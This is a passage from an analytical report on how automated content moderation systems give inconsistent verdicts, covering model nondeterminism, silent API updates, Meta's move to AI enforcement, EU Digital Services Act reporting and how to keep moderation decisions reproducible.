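1. To save time, the provider's computers process requests from many customers together in a batch.
2. The software chooses the order of its additions according to the size and shape of the batch.
3. A different order changes the last digits of the token probabilities.
4. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, the other one may now come out ahead.

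The verdict a customer receives can depend on how busy the service is, which the customer can neither see nor control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this a primary reason why most language model services give varying answers.

Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs differed between combinations, although storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation in accuracy. Reasoning models varied more than others, probably because one changed token can alter everything a model writes after it. A model that reasons for several hundred tokens before its verdict may reach many points where two tokens are almost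 equally likely, whereas a guard model that answers with a single word has only one point where this can happen.

### How often the verdict changes

A slightly different probability changes a verdict only if the text was already close to the threshold. The clearest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested Jev, a model that decides whether an answer meets a grading criterion. The study ran the same items five times on one day and confirmed that the same version of Jev answered every request. Depending on the question's wording, 4% to 36% of the items in one test set had exactly the same probability in all five runs. But only about 3% changed verdict, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

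Like arbitrariness, a count of items that change "at least once in five runs" overstates how often two calls differ. If one run differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs conflict, and if two runs differ from the other three, 6 pairs conflict. For the version of the question in which 2.9% of items changed, two runs would differ on 1.2% to 1.7% of items.

General language models can be less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two of them as judges of other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The test had just 29 questions, and the verdicts on most of them never changed at temperature 0, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 50% for one question.

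The largest set of repeated moderation runs is in *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026). They ran moderation systems five times on 1,400 requests to chatbots, 1,100 of them harmful, and on 1,300 pairs of requests and responses. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. They call the variation negligible because the standard deviation of accuracy between runs never exceeded 0.74 percentage points.

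Accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions. The paper doesn't report how many texts changed verdict, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If each text's verdict varies independently, with probability *p* of a flag, the variance of the number of flags in one run is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all texts. Two runs differ on a given text with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected number of changed verdicts is twice that variance.

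The published interval for OpenAI's moderation endpoint implies that the number of harmful requests it caught varied by only about one from run to run, which suggests about two changed verdicts among the 1,100. GPT-5.2 ran at its default setting instead of temperature 0, and its count had a standard deviation of about five, which suggests roughly 55 changed verdicts, or 5%. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but 5% is close to the rerun noise of 6.3% and 6.8% that Weng and colleagues measured for two other models in the GPT-5 series.

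An endpoint built for moderation may be almost perfectly repeatable while a general model from the same company changes one verdict in twenty. Both could change more verdicts on a real forum, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, whose verdicts are the most likely to change.

Some models also fail to give a verdict on some requests. In an average run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned one for only 1,124 of the 1,400 requests. A platform then has to decide whether to publish, hold or resubmit the post, and resubmitting gives the model another chance to answer differently.

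### Perspective's silent updates

Rounding errors affect a few borderline texts at a time, but an update can change thousands of verdicts in the same direction. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the roughly 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which the dataset's creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020.

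| | Scored by September 2020 | Scored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Prompts at or below 0.5 | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Between 2020 and 2023, Perspective's verdict changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 prompts and the other way for only 232. These counts give a net drop of 46% in toxic prompts, although the paper reports 49%. About 10% of verdicts changed, only slightly more than Gomez and colleagues measured for a change of seed. But a new seed moved verdicts both ways and left accuracy the same, while nearly all of Perspective's changes went one way. A website that held comments scoring above 0.5 would have held about half as many of these texts in 2023 as in 2020, without changing its settings.

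The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary comments. RealToxicityPrompts chose a quarter of its sentences because the version of Perspective in use at the time scored them above 0.75. Some of those high scores were mistakes, and a new version with different mistakes would lower them even if it was just as strict overall. After the update, the number of sentences in that top range fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. Some of that fall comes from this selection, but rescoring alone isn't enough to measure how much.

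Many of the changes look like improvements. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in prompts that were no longer classified as toxic, and the largest drops in score included sentences with foreign names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". Among the prompts newly classified as toxic, the largest increases seemed to involve slurs. An update that reduces false positives is good for users, but it means that old and new scores cannot be compared.

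#### Rankings that mixed old and new scores

Researchers also used Perspective to rank language models by how often they produce toxic text. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark, covered 37 models at the time. Its maintainers scored each model's output when they added the model, and kept that score. Models added in different months could therefore have scores from different versions of Perspective.

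When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models. Because rankings are relative, 24 models changed position. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th least toxic to 23rd, after its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model dropped three places even though its share stayed at 10.1%.

These changes are small, which is a reason not to take the ranking too seriously in the first place. After rescoring, the models in 23rd and 34th place were only 1.1 percentage points apart. The least toxic models stayed near the top throughout, so a reader could have identified the clearly better models from either set of scores. But HELM's middle ranks were out of date less than six months after it began running.

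A similar problem affected research on making language models less toxic. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt, averaged over the prompts) of 33.2% in its original paper. Rescoring the same outputs a few months later gave 23.6%. A new method that was no better than UDDIA could therefore have appeared almost ten points better if its fresh scores were compared with the published 33.2%.

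Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not notify users of every one.

### Closing Perspective and saving its scores

The damage to research depends on what researchers used Perspective for. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues classified the 241 papers in their survey. Eighteen were critiques, and 83 tested Perspective, often as a baseline for a new classifier. The remaining 140 relied on it as a measuring instrument: 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered training data for language models and 61 evaluated language models.

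Silent retraining is most harmful in that last group of 140. A study that used Perspective to follow a forum from 2020 to 2023, for example, might conclude that toxicity had fallen when only the scoring had changed. Perspective had no version numbers and no public log of changes, so customers could not request an older version to check. After the service closes on 31 December 2026, they won't be able to rescore old texts with the current version either.

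Hartmann and colleagues limited this loss by saving Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Their archive also contains the details of each query and an identifier for each text, but not the texts themselves. Because it holds scores instead of flags, researchers can measure the churn from switching to a new service at any threshold. They can also still calculate Perspective's error rates on datasets that have human labels.

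The archive can't replace a working service because it can't score new comments, so it is no help to a newspaper whose readers' comments aren't in one of the 77 datasets. It also can't be used to repeat the word-swapping and SHAP tests in the 2024 audit, which need scores for sentences that auditors write or alter. Some texts will also disappear, since users of the archive have to get them from the original datasets, and posts from social media platforms may no longer be available.

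The archive also captures Perspective only as it was in the summer of 2026. It can't recover the version used in a paper from 2019 or 2021 unless the researchers saved their own scores. If such a paper and the archive give different scores for a text, it may be impossible to tell whether the researchers made a mistake or Jigsaw had updated the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, which would preserve far more than the archive does.

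A website that still uses Perspective has until the end of the year to save scores for its own comments, but only within its existing quota, because Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger ones in February 2026. If the website saves the comments and its moderators' decisions with the scores, it can use them to test a replacement. It could, for example, choose a threshold at which the new service flags the same share of comments as Perspective did. That would keep the moderators' workload steady, but it wouldn't make the new service flag the same comments.

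### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Perspective's customers could not avoid updates, whereas OpenAI's can request a dated model. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's endpoint because the model behind the name ending in "latest" may change. The criticism is fair for customers who use that name, but Hartmann and colleagues overlook the dated model.

A dated name protects customers only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 28 April 2025 the company gave six months' notice for three names from the endpoint's previous generation: text-moderation-latest, text-moderation-stable and the numbered version text-moderation-007. All three had the same shutdown date, 27 October 2025, so customers who had chosen the numbered version had to move to omni-moderation at the same time as everyone else.

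The providers' arrangements differ as follows:

| | Fixed version available | Latest retirement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No | Whole service closes on 31 December 2026 | None from Jigsaw |
| OpenAI's endpoint | Yes, omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | text-moderation, 27 October 2025, after six months' notice | omni-moderation |
| Mistral's endpoint | Yes, numbered models | Model 2411, deprecated | Model 2603, with different categories |
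| Downloaded guard model | Yes, the customer's own copy | None, as long as the customer keeps the copy | Customer's choice |

Six months' notice is enough time to run the old and new models side by side and adjust thresholds, but it is short for a researcher who follows a forum over several years or a platform that has to explain an old decision. Once the old model is gone, neither the researcher nor the platform can find out how that model would have judged a slightly different text. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that notice periods for language models in general ranged from none to six months.

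#### Does a dated model stay the same?

OpenAI describes snapshots, its dated and numbered model versions, as a way to keep a model's "performance and behavior" consistent. Facchini tested one snapshot of GPT-4.1, a general model, in September 2025 and again a year later. Both tests asked the model how much to invest in a start-up and varied only the founder's name and university.

In 2025 the model gave founders with French names larger sums than founders with white American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. In 2026 this difference was gone. In another run five weeks later it was 0.07 standard deviations, so ordinary variation between runs seems too small to explain the change.

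The evidence is good but not conclusive. A joint test of all nine differences that Facchini examined was significant (p = 0.005), but no single difference was significant under the stricter analysis, which allows for the small number of names. The 2025 responses also have no record of which model produced them, so Facchini had to rely on the program that sent the requests to identify it. If the finding is right, something around the model probably changed, such as the hardware, a default setting or a safety filter. Facchini calls this version drift, as opposed to product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model itself.

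Nobody appears to have run the same test on a moderation endpoint, but Waibl and colleagues come close. They compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. The share of harmful content that each system caught had changed by the following number of percentage points:

| System | How they ran it | Change on requests | Change on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | API | +0.1 | −1.0 |
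| Lakera Guard | API | −1.2 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | API | +3.9 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | API | −4.3 | +0.2 |
| WildGuard | Own computer | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| ThinkGuard | Own computer | +9.0 | +9.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Own computer | −6.5 | −8.6 |

The largest changes are for ThinkGuard and ShieldGemma, which ran on the researchers' own computers, where no provider could have updated them. Something in the test itself must have changed, perhaps the prompt format, the software or the way the researchers turned an answer into a verdict. The same could be true for Lakera Guard and Gemini, which were tested through an API, so their changes don't prove that the providers updated them without announcing it.

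OpenAI's endpoint was among the most stable, although individual decisions can change even when the totals stay the same. The results for ThinkGuard and ShieldGemma show that downloading a guard model isn't enough to keep its decisions fixed. Reproducing an old decision also requires the original prompt, settings and software.

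## Evidence from platforms in use, and what the law asks them to report

Waibl and colleagues knew which systems they were testing and could send the same texts again. Outsiders can't do that on a large social network, because they can't see the model, its prompt or most of the posts it has classified. Evidence about real platforms comes from company statistics, appeals, employees and mistakes that reach the news. These sources can show that a platform makes mistakes, and sometimes roughly how many, but they are weak evidence about inconsistency because none of them compares two systems on the same text.

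### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

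Meta also reported that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages. Perspective, for example, covered German, but Nogara and colleagues found that it was biased on German text.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it consistently beats current methods. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for some formats by the end of 2026. That deadline fits awkwardly with the promise to wait until each system performs better.

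In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they complained that the AI systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. But according to the Guardian passage quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, some teams were cut by half or two-thirds, which would leave some with only a third of their staff.

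Employees can see failures that no published statistic covers, but they probably see difficult and disputed cases more often than routine ones. They also gave no count of errors before and after the change. Their account is good evidence that the systems have problems with nuance and language, but not that the systems make more mistakes overall than the people they replaced.

Known mistakes on political pages can't provide an error rate either. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions in autumn 2026 on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. All three cases were prominent, and a small club whose page disappeared would be much less likely to reach a journalist.

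### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta rejected the employees' account. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the AI systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations. These gains are far smaller than the one for sexual solicitation in March, which suggests that Meta's early example was not typical.

Both percentages are relative, so their meaning depends on how well the people did. If reviewers found 600 of 1,000 violating posts, finding 10% more means finding 660, and the misses fall from 400 to 340. If they found 900, the AI found 990 and the misses fall from 100 to 10. (If both judged the same posts, the people can't have found more than 91% of the violations, since 10% more would then exceed the total.)

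"Mistakes" is also ambiguous, because it could mean only wrong removals or include misses too. If it means only wrong removals, and people remove 910 posts correctly and 90 wrongly, the AI would remove 1,001 correctly and 78 wrongly. The share of removals that are right would rise from 91% to 93%, but about one removal in 14 would still be wrong.

The total number of wrong removals could increase. If the 13% refers to mistakes per post reviewed, the AI makes more mistakes than people did once it reviews over about 15% more posts (1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15). A test on posts that users had reported also wouldn't show how the system performs on the far larger number that nobody reported.

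Meta didn't specify who decided what counted as a mistake, or whether "humans" meant contractors or its own specialists. If the most experienced reviewers' decisions were used as the correct answers, a model trained to imitate those reviewers would be scored as correct when it repeated their errors.

An average also can't answer the complaint about languages. Suppose people made 1,000 mistakes in the test, with 800 on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages:

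| | People | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| Other languages | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish figures for wrong removals and missed violations separately for each language, based on a random sample of posts. The people judging the sample should not know which decisions the AI made.

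### Meta's own measure of wrong removals

Meta does publish one statistic that doesn't depend on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates the precision of its removals: people label a sample of them, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties. (In its worked example, Meta writes "incorrectly" where it must mean "correctly".)

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave average precision, the same measure, as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong may therefore have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. This is compatible with Meta's claims for its AI systems, but the figures combine decisions by people and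 machines, and Meta was still extending the measurement to more kinds of enforcement.

The same mistakes look tiny when Meta divides them by everything users post. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed less than 1% of all content and wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The share wrongly removed resembles a false-positive rate. Both this measure and precision, the share of removals that were correct, are legitimate, but precision is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

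A global average can also hide poor results on hate speech. If hateful conduct made up 2% of removals and only 60% of those were correct, overall precision would still be 91% if 91.6% of the other removals were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists appeals, restored posts and the "proactive rate" for hateful conduct, but not precision. The proactive rate is the share of violating content Meta acted on that it found before users reported it. It excludes violations that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so it can be high even when Meta misses many violations.

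Short failures also barely show in averages. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. If the number had doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would have risen by only about 3%.

#### When the measurement changes

Meta also estimates the prevalence of violating content, meaning its share of views. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this increase of about half to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Updates to Perspective could similarly make a forum seem less toxic without any change in what users post.

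On Facebook, prevalence in the same category later fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The models may well have helped, but Meta had announced in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so enforcement and measurement were changing at the same time. If the enforcement and measurement models miss the same violating content, the prevalence figure will leave out content that enforcement failed to catch. Meta could separate the effects by labeling the same samples with both the old method and the new one.

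### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose some of this information. The articles most relevant to automated moderation are these:

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 15 | Publish a report on moderation at least once a year, including the purposes, accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| 17 | Give affected users a statement of reasons for a restriction, including whether automated tools detected the content or took the decision |
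| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and don't decide the complaints by automated means alone |
| 42 | For very large platforms, report every six months and break down accuracy by official EU language |

Small companies are exempt from Articles 15 and 20. Under the Act's preamble, a newspaper's comment section may count as a side feature, which would exempt it from Article 20 too. Article 17 would still apply, because the newspaper stores its readers' comments.

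The breakdown in Article 42 is the kind of evidence needed to check the Meta employees' complaint, but it covers only EU languages, which excludes, for example, Arabic and Hindi.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that a newer regulation with reporting templates requires platforms to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", along with the method of calculation. Read literally, this makes recall and accuracy uninformative. Removed posts include no misses, so recall, which is one minus the miss rate, is always 100%, and accuracy equals precision. A platform can calculate a meaningful recall only if it also has people label a sample of the posts it left up, so readers need to know the method to interpret the percentage.

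The Act also created a public database of statements of reasons. It records details about each restriction, but not the text of the restricted post or any posts that stayed up. Researchers can use it to count hate speech removals on two platforms, but not to check whether both would have treated the same post alike.

The database's records of automation have also been unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, and the European Commission says their categories now match those in the database. Inconsistencies between the reports and the database were still on the agenda in December, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency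 obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

#### Companies that only supply an API

According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reporting duties apply to "providers of intermediary services". These services, such as social networks and web hosts, transmit or store other people's information. A company that only receives a text from a platform and returns a score doesn't seem to be such a provider, so the Act probably doesn't require it to publish error rates or explain a verdict to the person who wrote the text.

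The platform has those duties, whether it built the tool or bought it. If a newspaper group large enough to fall under Article 15 used OpenAI's or Mistral's endpoint, it would have to report how accurate the tool was for the group's purposes. The supplier's benchmark results would be a poor substitute, because audits of APIs found that error rates varied greatly between datasets. The supplier could also replace the model between reports. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and provide test results, but a small customer may have little power to negotiate those terms.

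### Why the published error rates aren't comparable

Large platforms' figures look as if one could rank them:

| Platform | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first half of 2026 | about 91% precision | Sampled removals worldwide, by people and machines |
| Instagram, first half of 2026 | about 92% precision | Sampled removals worldwide, by people and machines |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 97.6% "confirmed as correct" | Automated decisions in the EU |

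TikTok's figure, quoted by Social Media Today, comes from its EU report published in 2026. Meta's figures come from its voluntary worldwide reports, not its reports under the Act. By these figures, 2.4% of TikTok's automated decisions were wrong, compared with about 9% of Facebook's removals. But the platforms enforce different rules, and the comparison also depends on what "confirmed" means. If a decision counts as correct unless a user successfully challenges it, mistakes that nobody appeals are counted as correct decisions.

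Error rates in earlier EU reports were also hard to compare. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) contrasts an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% for Instagram with an "error rate" of 1.4% for TikTok, and concludes that such comparisons are unreliable because the terms lack standard definitions. TikTok's later rate of 2.4% could reflect more mistakes, a different method or both.

Even a low error rate affects many people. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, TikTok would have made about 2.3 million mistakes. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

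#### Appeals

An invented platform shows how far apart the possible "error rates" can be. Users write 100 million acceptable posts. The platform removes a million posts in total, 100,000 of them wrongly. Of the users whose posts it wrongly removed, 5% appeal, as do 1% of the others. That makes 5,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it can publish any of these:

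| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 100,000 / 100 million | 0.1% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 100,000 / 1 million | 10% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 5,000 / 14,000 | 36% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 5,000 / 1 million | 0.5% |

The third figure overstates the share of wrong removals because people with a good case appeal more often. The fourth understates it by a factor of 20 because most people don't appeal. A platform could improve the fourth figure just by making its appeal form harder to find.

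In October 2025, EU Reporter (2025) reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. If the finding is correct, the platforms' overturn rates would miss some mistakes that a better appeals system would have revealed.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users across platforms appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and won reversals in 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions they considered. Neither percentage measures how often platforms are wrong. Some reversals don't indicate a mistake, since Meta also restores posts when circumstances change.

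Appeals Centre Europe, one of those bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), for April 2025 to March 2026, describes recurring flaws in enforcement and cases in which platforms withheld the disputed content. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the centre found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases. The centre's reviewers are independent of the platforms, which makes their verdicts more credible than a company's own labels. But users choose which cases to bring, and the cases include decisions by people as well as machines.

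There is even less evidence on misses. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from a network of groups that monitor online hate, gives removal rates of 61.6% on TikTok and 60.4% on Facebook for content reported through ordinary user channels. On X, about half of the reported content was removed. These rates are based on different posts on each platform and exclude hate that nobody reported. The gap of about one percentage point between TikTok and Facebook is therefore no reason to prefer either.

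### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, took public comments in 2026 on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It accepts that language models could help platforms review more content and explain decisions better, but wants companies to consider three problems when designing, testing and supervising the models.

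CyberWell wants models to take context into account. It cites a video that celebrates the Holocaust and uses a juice-box emoji for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The caption contains no slur, and the API audits found that systems often miss this kind of implicit hate speech. CyberWell also wants models to find violations anywhere on a platform, including in usernames, comments and audio.

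Its remaining concern is that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. A benchmark of isolated texts can't detect this because it doesn't include follower counts. Meta could test for it by giving a model the same post with different account details, just as Fasching and Lelkes varied the names of groups.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, has concentrated on users' ability to challenge automated decisions. In 2020, it argued that the automation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, highly transparent and easy to appeal (York and McSherry, 2026). By July 2026, the EFF had accepted that automation would remain, and *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026) discusses what companies and lawmakers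 should do about it.

The Board does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026. Meta responds publicly to each of the Board's recommendations but need not adopt them. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326, and for 80% of these it had committed to implementing the recommendation or exploring whether that was feasible.

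## What it takes to make a moderation policy reproducible

Meta and TikTok publish figures about their mistakes, but those figures don't show why they removed a particular post or whether they would remove it again next month. A platform that wants to answer such questions first has to decide which kinds of consistency are worth pursuing. Perfect consistency is useless on its own, because a system can achieve it by flagging nothing.

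### Does an arbitrary verdict wrong anyone?

Gomez and colleagues, who measured how many verdicts change with the random seed, argue that such verdicts violate human rights. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties:

- Article 19 permits restrictions on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a legitimate aim. A removal that depends on the seed follows from no rule.
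- Articles 2 and 26 forbid discrimination. If a new seed changes more verdicts about one group than about another, the groups don't get equal protection.
- Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing. Nobody can appeal against the effect of a seed, because it shows only when someone trains several versions and compares them.

The treaty applies to companies through laws such as the Digital Services Act, but it mainly binds states, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. They want more openness about arbitrary verdicts and more human review for some topics and kinds of speech, but they don't want platforms to give up automated moderation.

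Their boldest claim is that randomness violates rights even when the verdict is correct. Suppose a post openly calls for violence against Muslims, and 34 of 35 versions flag it. The claim implies that removing the post wrongs its writer because one version would have missed it, which is hard to accept when the rule plainly covers the post. By the same argument, human moderation would also violate rights, because chance often decides which moderator opens a post, and moderators disagree too. The argument is much stronger for borderline posts, because someone who loses one deserves a reason based on the rule rather than on a random seed.

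The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose work Gomez and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, doubt that arbitrariness alone wrongs anyone. They discuss hiring and lending, and argue that an algorithm does follow a rule, so the complaint must be that the rule serves its owner's aims badly. A bank that rejects a borrower who would have repaid loses profit, but it has no duty to the borrower to pursue profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman allow for other wrongs, such as racial discrimination or breaking a promise to decide by announced criteria.

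That last exception seems to cover most platforms, because they publish their rules and people rely on them when they post. So even on Creel and Hellman's view, a user could object to an arbitrary removal on the grounds that the platform failed to apply its own rule. The objection would be equally good whether the cause was a random seed or a badly written prompt.

Creel and Hellman worry more about scale. If many employers buy the same screening tool, it rejects the same applicants at all of them. In moderation, suppose three forums each wrongly remove 5% of acceptable posts. If their errors are unrelated, all three would remove only one acceptable post in 8,000 (0.05³). If they use the same system, all three would remove one in 20. Each forum's error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared system, people whose posts are wrongly removed from one forum can't post them on the other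 two either.

Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent this. In tests on standard fairness datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same general model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

One remedy that Creel and Hellman favour is to keep several equally good models and pick one at random for each decision. On a forum, a user could then post the same joke twice and have it removed only once, which most people would call inconsistent. The decisions could still be reproducible if the forum logged which model it picked each time.

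### Differences that a rule explains

Platforms don't all need to reach the same verdict on a post. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) describes a "market for rules", in which users choose the platform whose rules suit them. The Reddit community r/aww, for example, bans sad content because its members come for cute animals. It can remove a post about a dying dog that another Reddit community would allow, without either community making a mistake.

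Two newspapers with identical rules against hate speech can make different decisions if one uses OpenAI's endpoint and the other uses Mistral's, both with the default thresholds. The first newspaper would remove a comment that scores 0.5 on both endpoints, and the second would leave it up. Readers could not have predicted this difference from the rules, and the editors probably did not choose it.

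A useful test is whether the platform's own policy can explain a difference in moderation decisions. That policy can include how strict to be. For example, a children's forum may choose to remove anything with a 20% chance of being abusive, as long as it makes that choice deliberately.

### What to write down

A moderation policy is reproducible if someone could later run the same text under the same conditions and get the same verdict, or else find out which condition had changed. That requires a record. For an invented newspaper, it might look like this:

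| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Hate speech rule, version 4, with its exceptions | Auditors judge verdicts by a rule that no longer applies |
| Model and version | omni-moderation-2024-09-26, hate score | A name ending in "latest" may point to another model next month |
| Prompt and settings | None here; for a general model, the full prompt and temperature | A small change, such as swapping the answer letters, can reverse many verdicts |
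| Threshold and action | Hold for review from 0.35 upwards | The score alone doesn't show what happened to the comment |
| Test set | 4,000 readers' comments, labelled under version 4, with the results | Nobody can tell whether a new system is better or only different |
| Date | In use from 1 March 2026; date of every query | Silent updates are impossible to trace |

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to keep similar records, and they single out prompts as a weak point because people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked Perspective's. Contributors to a widely used testing program from the research group EleutherAI raise a test's version number whenever a change would make old and new results incomparable, and they note the date and the reason. A newspaper could do the same for its prompt.

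Some suppliers don't disclose enough to complete the record. Only two of the five services in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues disclosed the date of their model. For the others, the query date and the saved score are the best available substitutes. Saving every score and verdict makes sense even when the model's date is known, because a general model may not repeat its verdict even if nothing in the record has changed.

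Keeping this record reduces users' privacy. To reproduce its verdicts, the platform must keep the posts it judged, including those it removed as abusive and those their writers have since deleted. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to consider who is speaking, who is the target and what came before. This would help with reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, but the platform would have to store that information too.

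### Replacing one system with another

Suppose the newspaper's supplier retires its model. The editors take 10,000 recent comments, of which the old system flagged 300, and run them through the new one. At the same threshold, the new system flags 520, which would give the moderators 73% more work. The editors therefore raise the threshold until it also flags 300:

| | New system flags | New system passes | Total |
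|---|---|---|---|
| Old system flags | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Old system passes | 90 | 9,610 | 9,700 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The total is back to 300 flags, but the two systems share only 210 of them. Ninety of the 300 comments that the old system flagged, or 30%, would now appear on the site, and 90 that it allowed would not. Churn is 180 out of 10,000 comments, or 1.8%, but an editor who is told only that figure will not expect the resulting complaints.

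Not all of these changes are bad. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) separates out "negative flips", where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. To count them, the newspaper needs people to label only the 180 comments on which the systems differ, because the other 9,820 verdicts can't make one system more accurate than the other. Suppose the labels come out like this:

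| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old system flags | 30 | 60 |
| Only the new system flags | 50 | 40 |

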